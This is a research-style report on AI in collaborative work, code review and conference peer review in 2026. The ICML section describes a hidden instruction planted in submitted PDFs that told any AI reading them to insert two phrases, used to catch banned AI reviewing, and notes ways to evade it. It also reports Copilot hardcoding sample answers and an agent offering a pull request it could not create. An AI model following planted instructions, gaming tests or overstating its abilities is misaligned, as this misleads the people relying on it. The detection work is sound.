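The students' ratings changed most on the question of who had carried out the work. On average, they lowered their own rating by 1.8 points and raised the chatbot's by 0.5. Their ratings of the chatbot's role in shaping the goals typically changed by 1.6 points, but some rose and others fell, and the average dropped by 0.4. So they had not consistently given the AI too little credit for the goals. Nine of the ten said that the analysis helped them notice things they had been unaware of, and several mentioned decisions that the chatbot had made without being asked.

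These changes show that the students' first impressions were easy to shift, but not that their second ones were more accurate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the students may simply have moved towards the numbers on the screen. One student objected that the tool gave no credit for the work of choosing among the chatbot's options, which leaves little trace in a conversation, though a person might remember it.

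CoTrace's scores are judgments by AI models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One of the researchers checked samples of its output and agreed with 92 to 97 percent of it, depending on the step. Estimates of how much each user had shaped the goals correlated with GPT-5.2's at 0.84 when Claude 4.5 Sonnet did the influence scoring, but at only 0.63 when a small Llama model did. The overall pattern held when the researchers added random errors to the judgments, but some of the real errors were not random. In several cases, the judging model credited the user for requirements that the AI had derived from a broad request, which would make the AI's share look too small.

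### Whether readers remember that an AI was the source

Source memory also matters for people who only read the AI's words, such as a co-author who receives a paragraph from a colleague. In *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026), 101 German speakers saw 84 trivia statements, supposedly to prepare for a pub quiz. Each statement appeared on a mock-up of one of six websites, three with AI-written content (such as ChatGPT) and three with human-written content (such as Wikipedia). In a surprise test later, participants saw the old statements mixed with new ones and said which website each had come from.

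Metzger and colleagues used participants' mistakes to estimate how often people who had forgotten which website a statement came from still remembered whether the source was an AI or a human. Someone who remembered only that it was an AI might wrongly answer "Gemini", but wouldn't answer "Wikipedia". The estimate was 0 percent for AI sources and 12 percent for human ones, although participants remembered the statements well. They hardly remembered the individual websites either, so they may have ignored sources altogether. The pages also had no explicit "AI" label.

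An explicit label doesn't guarantee that readers will know an AI wrote a text. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026), 383 German adults received a short text about nutrition with a note directly below it stating that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. After rating the text and drafting a message about it to a friend, only 41.5 percent reported that an AI was the source. The others may have missed the note or forgotten it, and the study can't show which. Either way, a reviewer who receives a disclosure may not have it in mind when judging the work.

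### Disclosures written from memory

Even an honest disclosure can therefore be wrong. Suppose a participant in the AI Memory Gap experiment had to list which of the 40 ideas came from the chatbot, and was as accurate on each kind of item as the table shows. The list would include about 12 of the 20 AI ideas, leave out about 8, and wrongly include about 4 of the participant's own ideas.

A disclosure of AI use is probably more reliable when it is less detailed. Someone who used a chatbot for a whole afternoon is likely to remember doing so, and the experiment gives no reason to doubt them if they say only that they used AI. But a claim such as "the ideas are mine and the AI only helped with the wording" is open to doubt, because it depends on the kind of memory that failed most often. In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026),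 Zindulka calls it unrealistic to expect students to disclose the details of their AI use from memory, and recommends documenting the process from the start.

A student who takes a thesis from a chatbot but types every word of the essay is in the position where participants were worst at telling which parts were theirs. If an instructor asks a week later whose thesis it was, the student could honestly but mistakenly claim it.

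## Do reviewers miss more errors when the source is hidden?

Reviewers often can't tell which parts of the work an AI produced, and the people who submit it may not remember. Not knowing makes reviewers miss errors only if they would have checked the work better had they known. The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from code. In one small experiment, developers who knew that an AI had written some code repaired more of its bugs. In a much larger experiment, it made no clear difference whether code was labelled as a person's or an AI's.

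### When knowing the source helps

Knowing the source helps a reviewer only if the AI's parts and the person's parts differ in how often they contain errors or in the kind of errors, and the reviewer checks them differently as a result.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. A pull request has ten parts. An AI wrote five of them, each with a 30 percent chance of containing an error, and a person wrote the other five, each with a 10 percent chance. On average, the AI's parts contain 1.5 errors and the person's contain 0.5, so three quarters of the errors are in the AI's parts. The reviewer has time to read five parts closely and skims the rest. Close reading catches 80 percent of errors and skimming catches 30 percent.

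The reviewer therefore catches 30 percent of all errors even by skimming, plus another 50 percent of those in the parts she reads closely:

share of errors caught = 0.3 + 0.5 × (share of errors in the closely read parts)

If the reviewer knows the source of every part, she reads the AI's five parts closely and catches 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 68 percent of the errors. If she doesn't know, she picks five parts at random, which contain half the errors on average, and catches 55 percent. To catch 68 percent without labels, she would have to read between seven and eight parts closely.

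| What the reviewer knows | What she reads closely | Share of errors in those parts | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source of all ten parts | The five AI parts | 75% | 68% |
| Nothing about the source | Five parts at random | 50% | 55% |
| That two parts are the AI's | Those two and three others at random | 56% | 58% |
| That two parts are the AI's | Only those two | 30% | 45% |

The last two rows show what can happen when only some of the AI's parts are labelled. A reviewer who assumes that a person wrote everything else may read only the two labelled parts closely. She then catches 45 percent of the errors, fewer than with no labels, but does two close readings instead of five. Two close readings of random parts would have caught only 40 percent, so the labels helped her choose what to read, but they also led her to stop too early. If she uses the three spare readings on random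 unlabelled parts, she catches 58 percent. Jarmak warns of this kind of false confidence when labels get lost as code is merged.

The benefit of the labels depends on the difference in error rates. If the AI's parts and the person's parts were equally likely to contain errors, the reviewer would catch 55 percent of the errors whichever five parts she read, and the labels would add nothing. If the two error rates were swapped, so that the person's parts had more errors, a reviewer who concentrated on the AI's parts would catch only 42.5 percent, fewer than if she had ignored the labels.

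### Whether AI code fails in different ways

Labels could help even with equal error rates if the AI and the person made different kinds of mistakes. Suppose the AI made only errors of logic, the person made only slips of detail, and the reviewer could check each part for only one kind. If the right check catches 80 percent of errors and the wrong one 30 percent, she would catch 80 percent with labels and 55 percent if she guessed without them.

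Some programmers believe the mistakes differ in this way. For *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 28 people who had just repaired code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. One said Copilot was more likely than people to get the logic wrong, while people were more likely to get details wrong. Others described mistakes they thought no person would make. In one program, Copilot had written the answers to the sample problems directly into the code instead of calculating them, and in another, a function for creating lions gave them feathers.

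Real code reviews do not clearly support this belief. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) classified reviewers' comments on open-source projects. Logic errors made up 9 percent of the defects that human reviewers reported in code by AI agents, compared with 16 percent in code by people. The difference was small by the usual statistical measure, and the figures cover only defects that reviewers noticed, but they give reviewers no reason to look mainly for logic errors in AI code.

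An AI's errors might also be harder to see. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that language models write code that looks plausible even when it is wrong, whereas an experienced reviewer can often spot a person's mistake by thinking about the problem differently. Spinellis also thinks that reviewers overestimate how well they understand AI code. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand will fail unless they understand it, but a reviewer can approve an AI-written change that has already passed its tests while wrongly believing they understand it. Psychologists have found that people similarly overestimate how well they can explain everyday devices, such as sewing machines and can openers.

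If Spinellis is right, labels could help much less than in the first example. Suppose that close reading caught only 50 percent of the AI's errors, because they looked so plausible, but still caught 80 percent of the person's. Knowing the source would then raise the share of all errors caught from about 44 percent to 45 percent. The AI's parts would still contain most of the errors, but reading them closely would find few more. However, Spinellis draws on general psychology and does not measure how often reviewers miss such errors, and some AI mistakes, such as the feathered lions, are easy to spot.

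### Telling developers that Copilot wrote the code

Before the interviews, Tang and colleagues ran an experiment on whether knowing the source helps. The 28 participants were mostly students, and only eight had used Copilot before. Each worked on three small Java programs: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management system. Copilot had written code for all three, and the researchers had chosen instructions that led it to make various kinds of mistakes. Participants had 20 minutes per program to find and fix the faults. They could run the code and ask Copilot for help, but couldn't use the internet.

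The researchers told a random half of the participants that Copilot had written the code. They told the other 14 nothing about its source, and 11 of them later said they had not realised that it came from an AI.

The informed group repaired 57.7 percent of the twelve bugs and the other group repaired 44.6 percent, a difference of about one and a half bugs per person. The informed group did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one.

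Informed participants also worked harder. They rated their effort at 6.39 on average, compared with 5.60 in the other group, and eye tracking showed that their gaze rested on the text for about 23 percent longer. They spent 28 percent less time reading the task instructions. They also seem to have used the editor's search and navigation tools more often to follow how the code fitted together, about 4.6 times per program compared with 2.8, but this difference could more easily be due to chance.

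All the bugs were in Copilot's code, so participants did not improve by shifting their attention from a person's parts to an AI's, as the reviewer in the invented example does. They probably improved by searching harder or looking for different problems. Jarmak interprets the experiment similarly, pointing out that the disclosure helped indirectly, by leading people to look for more evidence, which then helped them with the repairs.

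Another possible explanation is that Copilot helped the informed group repair bugs that both groups had found, since the informed group seems to have used it more, about 11 times per program compared with 6. The score counted only successful repairs, so it doesn't separate finding an error from knowing how to fix it.

The experiment also could not show the harm of too much suspicion, because every piece of code that participants had to check contained a bug. In ordinary work, a suspicious reviewer may reject or rewrite correct code. Some participants deleted most of Copilot's code and wrote their own, which would waste time if the original worked.

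The size of the benefit is very uncertain. With 14 people in each group, the result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.042). If the test compared participants' average scores, the data are compatible with a true gain of less than 1 to about 26 percentage points. Tang and colleagues also compared the groups on many other measures, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance.

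### Labelling code as human or AI

Other researchers have shown every participant a source label and varied the source it named. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment. Its 385 participants reviewed a code change that included a suggested rewrite of a particular piece of code, which a developer can accept with a single click on platforms such as GitHub. Each participant saw either simple or complex code, with a label attributing the rewrite to a person or to an AI.

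Singh and colleagues distinguished between two reviewer mistakes, accepting a wrong revision (over-acceptance) and rejecting a correct one. Reviewers of complex code accepted wrong revisions significantly more often than reviewers of simple code. The human and AI labels had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, and there was no clear sign that they mattered more for complex code.

The reviewers did not make clearly better decisions when they thought a revision came from an AI, but they made worse ones when the code was hard to follow, whichever label it had. Complexity may therefore be a better guide than the source to where a reviewer with limited time should take extra care, and reviewers can see it in the code even when the source is hidden.

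In an earlier experiment, Huang, Leach and colleagues (*Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, 2020) studied attitudes to automated repair tools, which generated bug fixes before modern AI assistants existed. They showed 37 students 60 short pull requests from real projects while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The students saw each pull request for 25 seconds and either accepted or rejected it. People had written all of them, but the researchers attributed a third to men, a third to women and a third to machines. The same pull request had different labels for different students.

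Students accepted 78.0 percent of the pull requests labelled as written by a machine, 79.7 percent of those labelled as written by a man and 84.4 percent of those labelled as written by a woman. Huang and colleagues conclude that people are biased against code by machines. However, the acceptance rates for the machine and man labels differ by only 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 570 decisions per label. Most of the variation across the three labels comes from the higher acceptance of code attributed to women. Students also spent the same average time, 21.7 seconds, on pull requests labelled as a machine's and as a man's.

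The bias is clearer in what the students said afterwards. They made 23 comments that the machine's code was worse and 8 that it was better, although no machine had written any of it. The researchers did not measure whether the students' decisions were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether the labels made them miss more errors.

A smaller study, *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), did measure this. Ten students reviewed six bug fixes for a program that draws charts. Half the fixes were randomly labelled as the work of a repair tool and half as the work of an invented programmer. The study found no significant difference between the two labels in how often the students accepted fixes, how accurate their reviews were or how long they took. But eye tracking showed that the students looked more at the tests when a fix was labelled as the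 tool's, and more at the code itself when it was labelled as the programmer's. With only ten students reviewing six fixes each, the study could not rule out a fairly large difference in accuracy.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because Tang and colleagues gave their participants true and useful information. Copilot had made the mistakes, so expecting its typical mistakes could help. The machine labels in Huang and colleagues' experiment were always false, and a student who looked for a machine's typical mistakes would have looked for the wrong errors. Singh and colleagues controlled for whether the revision was correct, so their comparison leaves out any benefit a label might have as a clue to how likely an error is. This resembles the version of the invented example with equal error rates, in which the labels add nothing.

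Singh and colleagues also gave both of their groups a label, while Tang and colleagues told only one group about the source. Most of the uninformed participants apparently never considered that an AI might have written the code, so any remark about where it came from might have made them more careful. To test this, Tang and colleagues would have needed a third group who believed that a person had written the code.

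The tasks gave participants different opportunities to act on what they knew. Participants in the Copilot experiment had up to an hour in total and could run the programs, so they could investigate after a warning. Students who had 25 seconds and two buttons could do little except become more or less willing to accept. Even reviewers who have time may not use it if they can accept a suggestion with a single click.

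Chance could also explain part of the disagreement. A small experiment that finds a significant effect tends to overestimate it, so the true benefit of knowing about Copilot may be well below 13 percentage points. The larger experiment could have missed a real effect. If each of the 385 reviewers made one decision, and half of them saw a wrong revision, the researchers would have had only about a 50% chance of finding a significant difference when the label changed over-acceptance by 13 points. They did find an effect of complexity in the same experiment, so that effect was probably larger than any effect of the labels.

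None of these experiments tested the invented example's assumption that reviewers see a mixture of human and AI parts and use accurate labels to decide which to read closely. The example's gain of 13 percentage points is therefore only an illustration. Jarmak recommends that teams test disclosure themselves by comparing equivalent changes with and without it, using their own tools and normal workload. A test of labels on individual parts would also need to include correct code, to show whether the labels led reviewers to reject more of it.

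### What reviewers say they do

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1 percent of respondents said they require more evidence for an AI's pull request than for a person's, 27.6 percent said about the same, and 11.3 percent said less. Respondents trusted AI code less than code written by people, and the gap was almost the same whether they had reviewed many AI pull requests or few.

The respondents also described what they do differently.

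| Response | For a person's pull request | For an AI's pull request |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low trust at the start | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Usually satisfied once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually satisfied once they have thought through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests to check complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
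| Rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Approve despite a remaining doubt, and record it | 19.8% | 5.5% |

These answers suggest that reviewers change how they check AI code more than how many checks they make. On average, they used about three methods to check complicated logic, whether or not an AI wrote the code. When it did, they ran the code themselves more often and spent relatively less time on the description. They were also less willing to treat tests as sufficient, which makes sense if the same AI may have written both the tests and the code.

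If reviewers really work this way, hiding the source could lead them to skip useful checks. But the checks they prefer for AI code may be less reliable than they think. More than half said they approve AI code once they have thought through the critical cases themselves. This depends on understanding the code, and Spinellis argues that reviewers are poor judges of whether they understand it.

The survey and the finding that labels made no clear difference concern different situations, though they seem to conflict. In an experiment, researchers can change only the label on the same code. The survey's respondents were thinking of real pull requests, which may differ in many other ways. Of the 158 who explained why AI pull requests were harder to approve, 40.5 percent mentioned that the AI lacked knowledge of the project, 29.1 percent mentioned code that looked right but was wrong, and 26.6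 percent mentioned the size or number of the changes. A reviewer can respond to a large change without knowing who wrote it, so some of the caution that respondents attributed to the source might remain if the source were hidden.

Respondents also answered the same questions about human and AI pull requests, so they could easily see that the two were being compared. Someone who thinks AI code deserves extra scrutiny could sincerely report reviewing it more carefully and still accept a plausible suggestion with one click.

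### What reviewers do in real projects

Records from software projects show what people did, but not why. Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations, each attached to a block of changed code, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. AI agents started more than half of the conversations, and only 6,519 involved a person reviewing an AI agent's code.

Conversations were 11.8 percent longer when people reviewed an agent's code than when they reviewed a person's. This is weak evidence of extra scrutiny, because the average conversation about a person's code had only 1.76 comments, so the difference is about a fifth of a comment. Some of the added length also came from the agents. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent offered to do so, then admitted that it couldn't create one, and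 the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering.

Reviewers also wrote different kinds of comments on people's code and agents' code. Questions meant to help them understand the code made up 31 percent of their comments on people's code and 17 percent on agents' code. With agents, they were more likely to suggest a change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness. They may have been giving the agent instructions more than examining its reasons. Rahman and colleagues cite another study of repositories that similarly found that people often guided or supervised agents instead of independently inspecting their code.

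The difference was larger after the first round of human review, when 47.6 percent of conversations about people's code ended with a related change to the code, compared with 17.5 percent for agents' code. This doesn't mean that reviewers found fewer real problems in the agents' work, because Zhong and colleagues counted a change only if it addressed the comment and was still there when the pull request was merged. An abandoned pull request therefore counted as having no change, even if the reviewer had found a serious bug. Many conversations with agents also continued beyond the first round.

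We can't tell from these records how many errors reviewers missed, because nobody knows how many errors the code contained. We can also learn little from them about hidden AI use, because Zhong and colleagues identified the author from the account that opened the pull request. Code that a developer generated with an assistant and submitted under their own name counts as human, as the refund function would. If much of the human group was partly written by AI, the comparison is mostly between open and possible hidden AI use, and the true difference between human and AI code could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

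The conversations also leave out code that nobody commented on, including the many pull requests by AI agents that received no human review. Some were presumably too trivial to need review, and reviewers may have looked at others without commenting. For those that nobody read, more information about the source could have helped only if it had led someone to review them.

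## What happened when conferences could not see which peer reviews AI had written?

When a scientist reviews a paper with a chatbot's help, the editor has to weigh the review without knowing how much of the writing or thinking was the scientist's. In 2026, three large machine-learning conferences dealt with this in different ways. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned most of its reviewers from using AI and hid a test in the papers to catch those who broke the ban. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it. NeurIPS gave some volunteers an AI tool and recorded how they used it.

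### What editors need from a review

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, several researchers in the field read it, score it and explain its strengths and weaknesses. In machine learning, the leading venues are conferences that review full papers. At ICML, one of these conferences, an area chair acts as an editor, reading a paper's reviews, leading the reviewers' discussion and recommending a decision. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML received 24,661 papers in 2026, up from 6,538 in 2023. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The conference needed nearly 18,000 reviewers, including "reciprocal reviewers", authors who had to review because they had submitted a paper.

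An area chair with three reviews normally treats them as three separate opinions. If two of the reviewers pasted the paper into the same chatbot and copied its verdict, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. The area chair may also ask a reviewer to defend a criticism, which is pointless if the reviewer never formed a view. Authors are affected too, because a reviewer who uploads their unpublished paper to a public chatbot may breach its confidentiality.

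Human reviews are not necessarily better, however. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with expert reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good, written by people who were well paid for them. The AI reviews were better by every measure they could construct. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw planted in a paper. Editors can also ask an AI for its opinion themselves, so the case for knowing whether an AI wrote a review depends mostly on independence, confidentiality and responsibility.

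### ICML's two policies

ICML banned AI in reviewing in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, its organisers surveyed past reviewers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one survey, which only 74 people answered, about 40 percent strongly preferred to review under a ban and about 30 percent strongly preferred to use AI. The organisers decided to have two policies.

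Under the no-AI policy, reviewers could not use language models at any stage, apart from incidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Under the permissive policy, they could ask an AI to explain the paper, find related work and polish text they had written. They could not ask it to summarise the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or write the review. In ICML's example of permitted use, a reviewer discusses the paper's concepts with the AI, writes down the strengths, weaknesses and overall judgment somewhere else, and returns to the AI only to improve the wording.

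The organisers hesitated over whether to let reviewers polish their text with AI. About 70 percent of survey respondents said they were likely to use AI for this, and about 40 percent said they would be hampered without help with writing. But if reviewers may polish their text with AI, AI wording in a review no longer proves that they broke a rule.

Authors chose whether to insist on the no-AI policy for their paper, and 29 percent of those in the main track did. Those who did also had to be willing to review under it. Among reviewers, 16 percent preferred the no-AI policy, 34 percent preferred the permissive one and 50 percent accepted either. ICML then matched papers with reviewers and gave each reviewer one policy for every paper they reviewed. About 63 percent of reviewers got the no-AI policy.

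ICML did not tell area chairs which AI policy applied to each reviewer. An area chair reading a suspiciously smooth review therefore couldn't tell whether the reviewer had used AI or was allowed to.

### Two phrases out of 170,000

ICML's test took advantage of the easiest way to get an AI to write a review, which is to upload the paper's PDF. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how it worked:

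1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They added an instruction to the PDF, hidden from human readers, telling any AI that read the file to include both phrases in the review.
3. They searched the submitted reviews for each paper's two phrases.
4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was merely mentioning it.

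The number of possible pairs is

170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 14.4 billion,

so the chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion. The chance of wrongly flagging a review is somewhat higher, because a review can contain several of the dictionary's phrases. One with eight of them contains 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs, and its chance of matching is 28 in 14.4 billion. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the no-AI policy were like this, the chance of even one false match would be about 53,000 × 28 ÷ 14.4 billion, or 0.0001. The eight phrases are only an assumption, but the result agrees with the organisers' own figure. They put the chance of incorrectly flagging even a single review at 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

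The test is also fair to people who write like an AI. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, point out in *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* that software that looks for typical AI style could wrongly flag the same person again and again. Here, the organisers chose each paper's pair of phrases at random, so a reviewer's style cannot make a match much more likely.

### What the test caught

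The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1.5 percent of the reviews under the no-AI policy. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their work, because more than half of their reviews had been flagged.

The harshest penalty was the rejection of reviewers' own papers. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2 percent of all submissions. The other 108 had no such paper. The organisers first announced, wrongly, that the 497 papers were tied to all 506 reviewers, and corrected this eight days later.

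The 795 reviews are a lower bound on violations. The test caught a reviewer only if they gave the PDF to an AI, the AI followed the hidden instruction, and the reviewer kept both phrases. In trials shortly before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time. But a reviewer could remove the hidden text, paste in only part of the paper, or put the AI's points in their own words. News of the test was public for almost the entire review period, so careful violators had time to take these steps. Agarwal and colleagues say the test may have caught only some of the most careless cases.

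Kim and colleagues later measured AI use in two other ways. They surveyed reviewers anonymously in July 2026 and ran samples of reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates from the finished text whether an AI wrote it.

| Measure | No-AI policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they used AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
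| Reviews Pangram labelled AI-generated or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The Pangram figures are for reviewers whom ICML had randomly assigned to a policy. The permissive column shows that the hidden phrases detect little AI use. They turned up in only one review in 34, though nearly all the surveyed reviewers had used AI, mostly in permitted ways.

The survey left out the reviewers whom ICML had caught. If the respondents were typical of the rest, about 2,400 more reviewers broke the ban, and the test caught roughly one violator in six. But only a small fraction of reviewers answered, so they may not have been typical. Reviewers who had won awards for their reviewing were overrepresented, although adjusting for this barely changed the result. Some violators may have been unwilling to admit breaking the ban, even anonymously. Others may have forgotten, since almost 10 percent of respondents were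 unsure which policy they had been under.

Pangram's figure under the ban is more than twice the survey's. A review counts as mixed even if AI contributed only part of it, and Pangram may make more mistakes on reviews from 2026 than on the older reviews researchers have used to test it. The true rate of violations is therefore uncertain, but both estimates are far above 1.5 percent.

### What a flagged review does not reveal

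Finding both phrases in a review is very strong evidence that an AI read the paper and that some of its output reached the review, but it doesn't show what the AI contributed. The phrases could appear in a review that someone had an AI write and pasted in unread. They could also appear if a reviewer studied the paper for a day, wrote a full report, and uploaded it with the paper to have the English corrected. Both reviewers would have broken the no-AI policy.

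Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, found that models sometimes add new criticisms when asked only to polish a review. This happened more often when the paper was attached, when nobody told the model to preserve the content, or when the word limit was longer than the draft. A reviewer who skims the polished version could submit a criticism without knowing that the AI had added it.

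The phrases also can't show whether the reviewer agreed with the review. Among survey respondents who had used AI under either policy, 82.6 percent said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews, and 83.7 percent said they had checked the AI's output very or extremely carefully. These answers are self-reported and flattering, but a reviewer can check an AI's criticism and then adopt it, which is the basis of judgment ownership. A few respondents described the opposite, including one who said the AI had sometimes influenced them to change their final judgment.

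Agarwal and colleagues said they were judging only whether ICML reviewers had used an AI after agreeing not to. They said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

### Whether to reject the reviewers' own papers

The best argument for the penalty is that the reviewers had promised to work without AI. They had said that they preferred the no-AI policy or would accept either, and nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy was held to the ban. Authors had insisted on reviews without AI for 7,041 papers and could not check that they were getting them. Reciprocal reviewers also owed their reviews in return for having their own papers considered, so refusing to consider those papers has some logic. The evidence against the reviewers was also much stronger than a detector's result based on their writing style.

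But rejecting a paper punishes everyone who wrote it. ICML's papers had at least three authors on average, and a flagged reviewer's co-authors may not have known how that person was reviewing. Papers were also rejected regardless of their quality. A flagged reviewer without a paper at stake lost only the reviews, so two people who did the same thing could face very different consequences. The penalty reached only violators who were careless enough not to rewrite the AI's text. Area chairs, who had no part in the violations, had to replace the deleted reviews.

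These objections apply more to the form of the penalty than to having one. ICML could have removed all 506 people from reviewing and barred them from submitting the following year, without rejecting their co-authors' current work. That would probably deter reviewers less, because losing a finished paper is immediate and embarrassing. Some of the survey's respondents favoured both kinds of punishment for low-quality or clearly AI-generated reviews.

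Deterrence may not last. Respondents who praised the hidden phrases also called them "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models can get around them. Many also blamed their use of AI on the number of papers they had to review, which a penalty does not reduce.

### Whether the ban changed the results

ICML had built a randomised experiment into its two policies. It assigned the no-AI policy to a random tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive one. It also randomly assigned one of the two policies to each of the 1,920 reviewers who would accept either, which let Kim and colleagues compare the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers.

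The policy made almost no difference to papers' acceptance rates or scores. ICML accepted 27.0 percent of the papers moved to the no-AI policy and 26.5 percent of the rest, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. On the 940 shared papers, the two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points. Reviews in the permissive groups were 5.5 to 7 percent longer. Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher for papers under the permissive policy, but about half of that difference disappeared when Kim and colleagues accounted for length. On the shared papers, the quality ratings did not differ.

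The experiment compared a no-AI policy with a permissive one, and many reviewers ignored the ban. Pangram labelled about 41 percent of reviews as at least partly AI-written for papers moved to the no-AI policy, and 63 percent for papers under the permissive policy, so the ban seems to have kept AI out of only about one review in five. Any effect of AI on a single review's score could therefore be about five times as large as the difference in scores between the groups. That would still be small. Allowing for chance, the results are compatible with AI raising a review's score by up to about a quarter of a point.

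The experiment also did not measure whether reviews were correct. Area chairs rated their quality, but people can mistake length for substance. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded with useless text. Under either policy, area chairs could have given a good rating to a review that missed a fatal error in a proof.

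Some reviewers broke the permissive policy too. In the survey, 36.5 percent of reviewers under it reported at least one forbidden use, such as having the AI brainstorm feedback or identify strengths and weaknesses. Another 40.7 percent had used AI to check technical correctness, which the policy neither clearly allowed nor forbade. Some said they had been unsure which uses were allowed. The area chairs who assessed the reviews had no specific guidance on AI, and 47 percent of those surveyed had used it in their own work.

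### ICLR's disclosure rule

ICLR's 2026 policy allowed reviewers to use language models but required them to disclose any use, even to improve grammar, and held them responsible for everything in their reviews. A reviewer who submitted false claims from an AI or broke a paper's confidentiality could have their own papers rejected.

When the reviews became public in November 2025, researchers began sharing bad ones. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's blog post, collects several examples. One reviewer complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because an AI had failed to read the figures. Another had pasted in a chatbot's answer, including its introductory remarks. One team withdrew a promising paper after it received two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram labelled as entirely AI-generated.

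ICLR responded that it would use detectors only to decide which reviews to look at, and would rely on area chairs to identify the bad ones. According to ICLR's retrospective, it ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs were to consider this when judging a review's quality. ICLR said it would exclude reviewers from future pools if they repeatedly wrote low-quality reviews, but didn't want to penalise people who had used AI for writing but made reasonable judgments.

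ICML and ICLR therefore penalised different things. At ICML, a reviewer could have their own paper rejected over an excellent review if it contained the two phrases. ICLR enforced its disclosure rule weakly, since reviewers could hide their use of AI without consequences if the review was good. ICLR's approach is fairer to someone who used AI well, but it gives area chairs a source label that may be wrong and may make them distrust a sound review. It also gives them more work, because they have to read the flagged reviews closely enough to judge them.

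### How many of ICLR's reviews did AI write?

Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, estimated that 21 percent of ICLR's 2026 reviews, or about 16,000, were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues tested how far such an estimate can be trusted. They took 3,499 reviews written between 2013 and 2017, before chatbots, and had several models produce other versions with different amounts of human input. The table shows Pangram's results on the harder part of their collection, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

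| How the review was made | Labelled "AI" by Pangram |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% |
| A person wrote it and an AI polished it | 3.1% |
| An AI expanded a person's main points | 92.6% |
| An AI wrote it from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% |

Polishing alone can't explain the 21 percent of ICLR reviews that Pangram flagged. If every reviewer had written their own review and had an AI polish it carefully, Pangram would have flagged only about 3 percent. Pangram flagged about 20 percent of polished reviews when the instructions to the AI were careless, but every reviewer is unlikely to have given careless instructions.

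The third row is more important. In those cases, a person wrote about 160 words of assessment and the AI expanded them to about 680. The person made the judgment, but Pangram nearly always labeled the result AI-generated because the AI had supplied most of the wording. Suppose that at some conference an AI wrote 10 percent of the reviews outright, expanded reviewers' notes into another 10 percent, polished 40 percent, and had no part in the remaining 40 percent. Pangram would label about 20 percent of the reviews AI-generated, though the reviewers had delegated their judgment in only half of those. The 21 percent is best read as an estimate of the share of reviews that an AI mostly worded.

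Mistakes that hardly affect such an estimate can be serious for individual reviewers. Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3 percent false positive rate at a conference with 75,000 reviews could produce 2,250 wrongful accusations. They conclude that nobody can currently enforce a rule that allows reviewers to polish their writing with AI but forbids more extensive use. A complete ban would avoid some of these false accusations because polishing would also break the rule. But Pangram labelled about three quarters of the polished reviews as human, so most of those violations would go unnoticed.

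### How AI-assisted reviewers score papers

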